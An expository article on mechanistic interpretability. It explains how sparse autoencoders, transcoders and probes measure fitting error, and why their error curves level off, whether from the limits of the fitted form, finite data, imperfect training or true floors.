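# Error plateaus in interpretability as evidence about the computation a model performs

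## What interpretability methods fit, and how they measure error

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs, in terms a person can follow. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight and record every intermediate value. But a large network has billions of weights, set by training rather than by a programmer, so researchers tend to fit a second, simpler model to some part of the network and study that. The mismatch between the two, called the fitting error, usually falls as the second model grows, but sometimes it levels off well above zero. This plateau could mean that the network computes in a way the second model cannot express. Whether it does depends on what the second model can express and on how the researchers measured its error.

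Researchers usually take this detour because a network's neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties it represents or computes with) than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few current tools work with neurons and argue that the field gave up on them too early. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study networks directly. If that is right, part of any fitting error comes from the detour and is weak evidence about the network. Anthropic's interpretability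 team long aimed to decompose whole networks into understandable parts, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes its turn over the past year towards nearer-term safety work.

### The transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that interpretability researchers now mostly use. It calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can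 have tens of thousands in large ones. At the end, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for each possible next token. Activations are the values in the stream, or inside a layer, on a particular input.

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works within one token position. Leaving out constants, and in slightly different letters from those of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, it computes

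MLP(x) = Σ_u g(x · r_u) w_u

Each neuron u in an MLP layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with its input direction r_u, applies a fixed nonlinear function g, and adds its output direction w_u, scaled by the result, to the layer's output. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Information from other positions affects this output only if earlier attention layers have already copied it into x.

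Attention layers do that copying. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is

head_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij W_OV x_j, where a_ij = softmax_j(x_i · W_QK x_j / √h)

Here h is the head's internal dimension, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The query-key matrix W_QK determines how much weight each earlier position gets, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what information the head moves from those positions. In "Ana dropped the glass because she", for example, some head's query-key matrix might give the position of "Ana" a weight of 0.9 when the network processes "she". The output-value matrix then determines which facts about Ana the head adds to the stream at "she".

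If we record a head's attention weights a_ij and hold them fixed, the rest of the head is a linear map. Elhage and colleagues recommend this approach, and much later work relies on it, but it doesn't explain how the head computes the weights.

### The fitted models

The simplest fitted model is the probe, which predicts a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is in French, from an activation vector. A linear probe computes p = σ(w · x + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and training finds the direction w and the offset b. This assumes that a single direction carries the property, so that the log-odds of "French" rise linearly as x moves along w. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the smallest version, with one input number, one weight and one offset, on 61 yes-or-no tasks.

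A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It takes an activation vector and tries to rebuild the same vector out of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E and the offsets b and c turn the activation x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is an offset plus a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of z, which pushes most latents to zero. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input, which fixes the number of active latents directly.

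The functional form assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, and that a single linear readout per latent, followed by a threshold, is enough to determine which directions are present.

A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE, but it approximates a layer's computation instead of describing what an activation contains. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each latent has one encoder direction, which determines how strongly it activates, and one decoder direction, which it scales by that activation and adds to the output. The transcoder must therefore approximate the whole layer as a sum of these contributions, with only a few latents active at a time.

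*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a rare comparison of SAEs and transcoders against a known answer, because its network was built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. An SAE trained on those outputs ended with 3.8 times the normalised error of a transcoder, although both decoders had the right form. A plausible reason is that the SAE has to recover the active vectors from their sum, whereas the transcoder receives the input the network used to select them.

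The cross-layer transcoder is a larger relative. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} D_{m→ℓ} z_m

A computation that the network repeats over several layers can then appear as one latent.

Swapping fitted parts into the network gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder and left the attention layers alone. Their largest version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Running a replacement model is a harsher test than fitting one layer, because each layer's errors disturb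 the inputs of the next. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders. The pictures keep their composition and rough outlines, and most of the damage is in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Another way to simplify a network is to find a circuit, a small subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or SAE latents, and whose edges are the flows of information between them through the residual stream. Fitting a circuit means choosing which nodes and edges to keep, on the assumption that a few of them account for most of the behaviour.

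| Fitted model | What goes in | What it predicts | Assumed functional form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One activation vector | A labelled property | One direction carries the property |
| SAE | One activation vector | The same vector | A sum of a few fixed directions, each found by one linear reading and a threshold |
| Transcoder | The input of an MLP layer at one position | That layer's output at the same position | A sum of a few units, each reading one direction and writing one |
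| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer, at one position | The outputs of that layer's MLP and later ones | As for a transcoder, but each unit writes one direction per later layer |
| Replacement model | The network's ordinary input | The network's ordinary output | The forms of all the fitted parts, chained together |
| Circuit | Inputs that call up one behaviour | The network's output on them | A few components and connections suffice |

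### Normalised error

A raw squared error is hard to interpret on its own, because activations in one layer may be a hundred times larger than in another. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial baseline. For example, a layer with a single output might give 8, 10 and 12 on three inputs, while the fitted model gives 9, 10 and 11. The squared errors add up to 2. If the model always predicted the mean, 10, they would add up to 8. The normalised error is 2/8 = 0.25, so the fitted model leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues use the mean as their baseline.

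With zero as the baseline, the denominator becomes 64 + 100 + 144 = 308, and the same three predictions score less than 0.01. Papers differ in which baseline they use. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives two figures for one set of replacement layers. The average length of the error vector is below 0.3 of the average length of the output, while explained variance is above 0.6, so nearly 0.4 could be unexplained. Both can be true because a large constant offset in the outputs, which any model with a bias term can reproduce, shrinks the first figure and has no effect on the second.

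Normalised error can also exceed 1, which means the reconstruction is worse than the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got this result in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* when they kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

That experiment also shows why researchers measure a second kind of error, the damage to the network's predictions. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when the altered network gives every next token the same probability as the original and grows as the probabilities differ more. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added one trained linear map to the output of the surviving neurons, KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, though normalised error stayed substantially higher than theirs. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs evidently makes little difference to the network's predictions.

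The score also depends on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4, they recovered 98.2% of the prediction quality lost by setting the residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream damages the network so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

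### Width and L0

Width is the number of latents in a dictionary or transcoder, and L0 is the average number active per input. If an SAE has 8 latents, and three tokens activate 1, 2 and 6 of them, its width is 8 and its L0 is 3. The transcoders for the Qwen-3 language models in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) have 163,840 latents, and the GPT-4 SAE had 16 million. Some latents stop activating during training, so the number in use can be smaller than the width. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million still activated.

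Reconstruction error and L0 mean little without each other. With unlimited width, a dictionary could hold a separate latent for every possible activation vector. One active latent would then rebuild any input perfectly, at an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing from it. Gao and colleagues call such an autoencoder "completely structure-less and uninteresting". At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions, because 1,000 independent directions can rebuild any vector in a 1,000-dimensional space, whatever those directions mean. An error of 0.1 is therefore a much stronger result at an L0 of 50 than at an L0 of 500. A curve of error against width is hard to interpret if L0 changes too.

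Errors are hard to compare across networks, even when width and L0 are known. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 0.115. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and an L0 of 235, yet its error was 0.217, nearly double. Haiku is a more capable network with more in it to explain, which is a more plausible reason for the higher error than the transcoder's width. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled series, where larger networks needed wider SAEs to reach a given error at a fixed L0.

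### Rank and the Jacobian

The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions it can write to, which always equals the number it can read from. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) turns the input (3, 1) into (10, 5) and the input (1, 0) into (2, 1). Every output is a multiple of (2, 1) and depends only on the input's first entry plus twice its second, so the map has rank 1. An active transcoder latent is also a rank-1 map. Rank applies to interactions too. A rank-1 piece of a query-key matrix multiplies one number read at the current position by one number read at an earlier position. A head with an internal dimension of 64, a common size, can combine at most 64 such pieces.

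MLP layers are nonlinear, so they have no single rank. Close to any particular input, though, they behave almost linearly, and the Jacobian is the matrix that describes this local behaviour. For example, suppose a function has outputs y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁. At the input (2, 3), its Jacobian has rows (3, 2) and (1, 0), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises y₁ by 0.03 and y₂ by 0.01. At (0, 3), the rows are (3, 0) and (1, 0). Changing x₂ slightly there has no effect on either output, so the rank is 1 instead of 2.

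Two functions can give the same output at a point and still respond differently to a small change in the input. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues therefore compare the Jacobian of a replacement layer with that of the original. They flatten each Jacobian into a vector, take the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors are proportional, and average it over inputs. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per active latent. With 50 latents active, its rank is at most 50, however many latents the transcoder has in total, so it cannot match the local behaviour of a layer that responds in 500 independent directions.

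Suppose a team widens a transcoder from 1 million latents to 2 million and then 4 million, holding L0 at 50, and normalised error falls from 0.22 to 0.21 and stays there. This would happen if no small set of rank-1 units could imitate the MLP layer, but it might also happen if the training run was badly tuned. We therefore can't tell from the plateau alone whether it reflects the network's computation or a problem with the transcoder's training.

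## Why an error curve goes flat

Suppose a transcoder's error stays at 0.21 while its width doubles from 2 million latents to 4 million. The best possible transcoder may have an error of 0.20 at both widths, with training coming within 0.01 of it each time. Or the best possible error could have fallen from 0.15 to 0.12 while the error added by imperfect training grew from 0.06 to 0.09. Both cases would produce the same plot, but the plateau is evidence about the MLP layer in the first case and about the training runs in the second.

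### The parts of the error

Statistical learning theory separates these causes by comparing the trained model with better ones. Let x be the input that the fitted model receives, y the target it has to predict, and R(f) the average squared error of a model f over everything the network might process. Then define

- f_best, the best possible predictor of y from x, whatever its form
- f_form, the best model that the assumed functional form allows at size n
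- f_sample, the model of that form and size with the lowest error on the training data
- f_trained, the model that training actually produces.

The error of the trained model is

R(f_trained) = R(f_best) + [R(f_form) − R(f_best)] + [R(f_sample) − R(f_form)] + [R(f_trained) − R(f_sample)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. R(f_best) is the error that remains because x does not fully determine y. The three brackets are, in order, the approximation error, caused by the limits of the functional form at size n; the estimation error, caused by finite data; and the optimisation error, caused by imperfect training. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) credits the optimisation term to Bottou and Bousquet. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls R(f_best) the Bayes risk and measures the optimisation error on the training data instead,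 which turns the equation into an upper bound.

| Part of the error | What lowers it | What adding latents alone does |
|---|---|---|
| Left open by the input | Supplying more of the input | Nothing |
| Approximation | More latents, more of them active, or a better-suited form | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
| Estimation | More training data | Can raise it |
| Optimisation | Longer or better-tuned training | Often raises it |

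Approximation error can't rise with width, because a wide dictionary can contain a narrow one and leave the extra latents unused. If an error curve turns upwards, the cause must therefore be the data or the training. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports such a rise in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the first two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, SAEs with 128,000 latents had a higher error than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0 of 50. The training budget grows more slowly than the width, so the widest SAEs are the furthest from convergence. Somewhat better training would have turned the rise into a plateau, which would have been much easier to mistake for a property of the network.

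Any team with a fixed budget faces this trade-off. Allowing a larger set of models lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error through overfitting (*Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning*, 2017), and training equally well on more data takes more compute. Probes are the most prone to estimation error because they may have only a few hundred labelled examples. SAEs and transcoders train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so optimisation error is usually the bigger problem for them. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-4 grows roughly as its width to the power 0.65, so an SAE sixteen times as wide would need about six times as many tokens. If every SAE in a sweep trains on the same number of tokens, the wide ones stop further from their best error than the narrow ones, and the curve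 flattens early.

Dead latents have a similar effect. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of an SAE's latents stop activating, so a point plotted at 10 million latents might belong at 1 million.

An error curve can also go flat because training minimises a different quantity from the one plotted. Suppose an activation is a vector of length 1 and one latent already has exactly the right direction. With a penalty of λ times the latent's activation a, training minimises (1 − a)² + λa, which gives a = 1 − λ/2. The reconstruction is therefore too short, with a squared error of λ²/4, or 0.01 for λ = 0.2. Making the SAE wider cannot remove this error, because the penalty causes it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count this shrinkage among the fitting errors that remain even when an SAE has found the right directions.

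### What the input leaves open

For a transcoder that receives the layer's complete input, R(f_best) is zero, because a network component computes its output from its input by a fixed rule. The residual therefore contains no noise, only approximation, estimation or optimisation error. (This fails for models that receive only part of the input, such as those restricted to one token position when the component reads several.) But a fixed rule can still be very hard to imitate. The scrambling functions in cryptography are deterministic, yet their outputs look random under any model that is practical to fit.

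*Sparse Transformer* includes a case where the transcoder's form cannot explain the plateau. The MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which eight are active on any input, and the transcoder had 8,192 latents with eight active, so training could have found an exact copy of the layer. The transcoder's normalised error stopped falling at 0.01, and its output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones. The SAE trained on the same layer's outputs stopped at 0.038, but training is a less certain explanation in that case, because one linear reading per latent may not be enough to identify the eight vectors in a given sum.

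The same study trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer, and its error was 0.078. The MLP was smaller, had a different form and was trained separately. Without further experiments, nobody can tell how much of the error came from each of these differences.

An SAE's target is its own input, so copying the input would give zero error, and R(f_best) is zero here as well. But the SAE has to describe the activation with a few active latents, and some activations may not compress this way. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case by training SAEs with 32 active latents on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell as about n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents on the real activations and more than 30 million times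 as many on the noise.

A rough count shows why the error falls so slowly on noise. The 32 active latents can match the vector exactly in 32 dimensions. In the other 736, the fit depends on whether the dictionary happens to contain a suitable set of directions, and each doubling of the dictionary adds only about 32 bits of choice. This suggests that even perfect training could not do much better than n^(−64/736), or about n^(−0.09). Gao and colleagues suggest that real activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some pure noise. The error would then fall quickly while the SAE fits the structured components, and slow down when mostly noise remains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead divides SAE error by content into absent features, linear error and nonlinear error.

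A probe differs because its label comes from outside the network. If annotators mislabel 5% of sentences at random, no probe of any size can match their labels more than 95% of the time. The label may also depend on something the text does not reveal, such as whether the writer is left-handed, or on information in the text that the network discarded before the probed layer. In these cases R(f_best) is large, and a flat curve for the probe gives no evidence about how the network represents the property.

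### A product that no linear model can predict

Suppose a component computes y = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages zero. A researcher fits ŷ = ax₁ + bx₂ + c. The best value of a is proportional to the covariance of y with x₁, which is

E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₁²] E[x₂] = 0

By the same argument b is zero, and c is zero because y averages zero. The best linear predictor therefore outputs 0 on every input, and its normalised error is exactly 1. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, then when x₁ is +1, y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so x₁ alone doesn't help predict y. More data only lowers the error towards 1 from above, as the regression stops fitting chance patterns in the sample.

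This is a true floor caused by a wrong form, but its height depends on the inputs. If x₁ averages 3 instead of zero, with a variance of 1, the predictor ŷ = 3x₂ leaves only a tenth of the variance unexplained. The component still multiplies its inputs, so a linear form describes how it works just as poorly as before.

The floor exists because the linear form has no size to increase beyond its two slopes and an offset. Two ReLU latents and an offset are enough to compute the product exactly when the inputs are +1 or −1:

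x₁x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

For inputs that vary continuously, adding latents keeps reducing the error, with no lower limit above zero. Jiao and colleagues review the general results behind this, which show that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like.

Shi and colleagues give a similar example from superposition. A network can store two features in a single number, for instance by having one raise it and the other lower it. Every linear decoder then leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. With a ReLU in the decoder, the unexplained fraction shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer, because they occur together less often.

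### A circle that needs ever more latents

Now suppose that the activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE may use one active latent from n evenly spaced directions. A point at an angle θ from the nearest direction has a squared error of sin²θ, because the latent's activation can adjust the length of the reconstruction but not its angle. The largest possible θ is π/n. Averaging over the circle gives

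error(n) = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n) ≈ π²/(3n²)

The error is about 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.050 with 8, 0.013 with 16 and 0.003 with 32. Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter, and there is no floor. Yet no single latent corresponds to the feature, which is the position on the circle, so the form is wrong for interpretation even though the error curve doesn't show it.

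Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty on points from a circle. Each latent was active on a short arc, and the SAEs used dozens of latents to cover the circle before the loss levelled off.

If a second latent can be active at the same time, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, so adding more latents doesn't help. Michaud and colleagues saw something like this when they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the direction. Their SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. The loss curve goes flat in this case because little reconstruction error is left. A researcher who looked only at the curve's shape, and not at its height, could mistake this plateau for a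 failure.

### Twenty dimensions

A circle has one dimension, so a few dozen directions cover it well. Surfaces with more dimensions need far more, because halving the spacing between directions takes twice as many on a curve, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface, and about a million (2²⁰) times as many on a 20-dimensional one.

Zador's theorem makes this precise for approximating a distribution by n fixed points, with each sample moving to the nearest one. Aydin (2025), in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*, shows that error measured as distance falls as n^(−1/d) for suitable distributions on d-dimensional space or on a curved d-dimensional surface. *Asymptotic quantization on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (2024) gives the more general rate n^(−p/d) for the p-th power of distance, so squared error falls as n^(−2/d). For the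 circle this is n^(−2), as above. For d = 20 it is n^(−2/20), so doubling n multiplies the squared error by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93.

Each doubling of the number of latents removes only about 7% of the error. An SAE with an error of 0.30 at 16,000 latents would reach 0.28 at 32,000 and still be at 0.20 with a million. On an ordinary plot, the curve would look flat over the last few points. Halving the error takes about a thousand times as many latents, and halving it again takes about a million times the original number.

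Twenty is a realistic number of dimensions. Zaher and colleagues estimate that activations have between about 15 and 26 local degrees of freedom at the six Gemma 2 layers they examined most closely. Real SAEs activate many latents at once, which helps. If 21 neighbouring latents can fire together, their combinations can follow the local slope of a smooth surface, and the error could fall roughly as n^(−4/20). Each doubling of n would still remove only 13% of the error.

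Transcoders face the same problem with functions. Jiao and colleagues review a result by Yarotsky, who showed that ReLU networks with n parameters can approximate any function of d inputs with s bounded derivatives to within about n^(−s/d). With s = 1 and d = 20, the squared error again falls as n^(−2/20). But they also cite an older result by Barron, in which the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs if the function meets a condition on its frequencies. The slope therefore depends on how well the target function suits the transcoder's form, and high-dimensional input does not by itself make the error fall slowly.

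Measured slopes can be shallower than any of these. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 on spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, where Zador's theorem would give at least 0.25. Part of the gap probably arises because their curves plot the whole training loss, including the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and inputs of length 1, that loss cannot go below 0.0975 at any width, and near this limit even a fast improvement in reconstruction looks like a shallow slope.

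### Unlimited width

The circle also shows why, as Gao and colleagues remark, an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct any activation with only one active latent. Suppose the SAE's directions fill the activation space densely, and each latent reads along the same direction that it writes. The latent with the largest reading is then the one closest in angle to the activation, and its reading supplies the right length. With enough directions, the angle between the activation and the nearest one becomes as small as we like. Gao and colleagues start each encoder as a copy of its decoder, and they point out that this starting point is already optimal at infinite width, so the SAE would not need training.

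If activations in a 768-dimensional space pointed in all directions equally, bringing the error down to 0.1 with one active latent would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. Real activations are more structured, but the example shows why the limit of infinitely many latents is a poor guide to the widths that researchers can train. Gao and colleagues at first expected their error curves to have no floor, because the error reaches zero in that limit, but they found that the fits were substantially better when they included one.

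Zaher and colleagues disagree about the limit. They argue that k active latents span a flat space of at most k dimensions, and a curved surface bends away from any flat space. In an appendix, they conclude that if k is smaller than d + d(d + 1)/2, where d is the dimension of the surface, some error must remain even with infinitely many latents. For d = 20 the threshold is 230, far above the L0 of 50 they mostly use.

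The argument fails because one set of latents doesn't have to serve a neighbourhood of fixed size. As the dictionary grows, different points can use different latents, so the neighbourhoods shrink, and the bend inside each shrinks even faster. The circle is a counterexample. It is curved and has dimension 1, and only one latent is active, so k = 1 is below the threshold of 2, yet the error goes to zero. Shi and colleagues also hold that curvature alone does not establish that the error has a limit above zero, and Zaher and colleagues leave the question open for real models in their main text.

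Their experiments still provide evidence about finite widths. On synthetic surfaces, with SAEs of 256 to 4,096 latents, the surface's dimension mainly predicted how fast the error fell, while its curvature better predicted the error at the largest width.

The infinite-width trick also works for transcoders. A transcoder could keep one latent for each tiny region of the input space and have that latent write the layer's output for that region. This would amount to a lookup table. Its output error would approach zero, but its Jacobian would still have rank 1.

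### Slow slopes and true floors

For SAEs and transcoders, "the wrong form" usually means one that cannot match the target at any practical size. Statisticians call a form misspecified when it does not contain the true function, and a linear predictor fitted to x₁x₂ is a standard example. For fitted models that can grow, it is more useful to let the term also cover forms that could match the target only at an impractically large size. A slow slope suggests that the fitted model is covering some structure piece by piece, as the latents do on the circle, when another form might capture it at once. Incompressible noise would also produce a slow slope, so the slope cannot identify the structure, or even show that there is any. A true floor means that the fitted model cannot capture part of the target at any size, because of its form, the input it was given, or the way it was trained.

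A slowly falling error and a true floor also lead to different decisions. If the error falls as n^(−0.1), where n is the width, a team can calculate that a thousandfold increase in width would roughly halve it, and may decide that the improvement is worth the extra width. If the error has reached a true floor, the team has to change something other than the width to reduce it.

It is hard to tell from a curve whether the error is approaching a floor or still falling slowly as a power law. Suppose that three SAEs, each four times as wide as the last, have errors of 0.300, 0.261 and 0.227. A power law with an exponent of 0.1 and no floor fits these numbers almost exactly. If the third error were 0.230 instead, a power law plus a constant, fitted exactly to all three points, would level off at 0.110. A slightly worse training run at the largest width could cause that 0.003 difference and so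 produce the entire apparent floor.

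## Estimating the floor in sparse autoencoders

To estimate a floor, researchers train SAEs of several widths at the same L0 and fit the curve

error(n) = A n^(−α) + B

to the results. The first term shrinks as the width n grows, and the constant B is the floor. Nobody observes B directly. It is an extrapolation beyond the widest SAE in the sweep, and the data often constrain it poorly.

### The scaling law for GPT-4

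The best-known estimate comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. They varied both the width n and the number of active latents k, and fitted one formula to the normalised error:

error(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second exponential does not contain n, so it is the floor. At k = 32 the formula reduces to

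error(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

With 2^17 latents (about 131,000), the first term is 0.22 and the total error is 0.42. With 2^24 latents (about 17 million), the first term falls to 0.10 and the total to 0.30, so the floor makes up two-thirds of the error. Coming within 0.01 of the floor would take more than 20 trillion latents, so the estimate of 0.199 depends heavily on the curve keeping its shape far outside the tested range. The 0.30 is also a prediction, because the team lacked the compute to train its SAE with 16 million latents to convergence and left it out of the series of converged runs.

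The floor also depends on k, falling from 0.22 with 8 active latents to 0.18 with 128. Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small k, and it can't hold for large k. It implies that halving the floor at k = 32 would take about 3,500 times as many active latents, or roughly 110,000, but reconstruction becomes trivial once k reaches the number of dimensions.

They say they do not fully understand why there is a floor. A language model's loss has one because even a perfect model cannot predict every next word, but an SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild. They tentatively suggest, based on the Gaussian test described earlier, that activations contain some unstructured noise. But even on pure noise the error kept falling slowly, so noise could bend the curve and make a fitted constant look necessary without creating a true floor.

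### What can fake or hide a floor

Errors measured at only two widths are not enough to identify a floor. Errors of 0.42 and 0.30 at 2^17 and 2^24 latents fit a power law with no floor and exponent α = 0.07, a floor of 0.20 and α = 0.16, or a floor of 0.28 and α = 0.40. Adding a third SAE with 2^20 latents would do little to distinguish the first two curves, which differ by only 0.007 at that width.

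Zaher and colleagues faced this problem when they refitted the law to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, so they could estimate a floor at just six layers. They assumed a floor of zero at the others, which underestimates α if a floor exists. At the six layers, floors were higher where activations were more strongly curved. The next section discusses curvature as a possible cause.

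Short training can produce what looks like an error floor. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports 96 runs training SAEs with 32 active latents on layer 15 of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. The runs combined four widths, three training budgets and eight amounts of distinct data. The table gives the lowest fraction of variance unexplained for each width and budget.

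| Training tokens | 16k latents | 32k latents | 64k latents | 128k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.327 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.289 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.319 | 0.297 | 0.280 |

Fitting the curve to the first three SAEs in the top row gives a floor of 0.334. The fourth SAE in that row is already below this, and the 64k SAE reaches 0.297 with ten times the training, so the apparent floor came from the training budget.

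The last three SAEs in the bottom row give a floor of about 0.23. Koriagin and colleagues get 0.24 from all 96 runs, using a law with one term for limited width and another for limited data. The agreement is reassuring, but their best SAE still leaves 0.28 unexplained, and each point comes from a single training run with no error bar.

Repeating the same data can also flatten the curve. An SAE cannot learn a feature that never occurs in the stored activations, however often it trains on them. At the largest budget, a 16k SAE needed about 20 million distinct activations to come within 0.005 of its best result, and a 128k SAE needed about 160 million. Reusing one store of 20 million activations for every width would therefore limit the widest SAEs most.

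The learning rate needs to change with width too. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converges falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so an SAE 16 times as wide needs about a quarter of the rate. Dead latents add little error when there are few of them. By the GPT-4 formula at k = 32, losing 90% of the latents would raise the reducible error by 45%, whereas losing 7%, the share that were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE, would raise it by about 1%.

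Differences in L0, the number of active latents, can hide a floor. Koriagin and colleagues trained one SAE that learned its own activation thresholds and settled at about 100 active latents. With a width of only 32k, it left 0.237 of the variance unexplained, slightly less than the supposed floor of 0.24, which applies only at 32 active latents. If L0 rises with width in a sweep, the error may keep falling where it would otherwise have levelled off.

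A flat loss curve doesn't guarantee that training has finished. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss of SAEs trained on a small modular-arithmetic transformer levelled off by epoch 20, but SAEs started from different random seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Analysing the error at epoch 20 would have given results that depended partly on the seed.

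Even a well-measured floor may be unrelated to what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs on trained Pythia language models with SAEs on randomly initialised ones. The reconstruction scores were similar in many settings. A floor would be better evidence about learned computation if a randomly initialised copy of the network had a different floor.

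### Splitting the error in two

A fitted floor gives the size of the remaining error but not its contents. Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore studied the error vectors themselves. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE they

1. computed the error e = x − x̂ for every activation x
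2. fitted a linear map from x to e on 150,000 of the activations, and called its prediction the linear error
3. called the remainder the nonlinear error, and measured its share of the variance of x on the other 97,000 activations.

They then compared SAEs of different widths. An example with two features shows why they used a linear map. Suppose x = af + bg, where f and g are perpendicular directions, and the SAE has a latent for f but none for g. Its error is bg, the part of x along g, so a linear map can predict it perfectly from x. Features the SAE has not yet learned should therefore show up mostly as linear error.

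The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors. It explained less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² between 70% and 95%.

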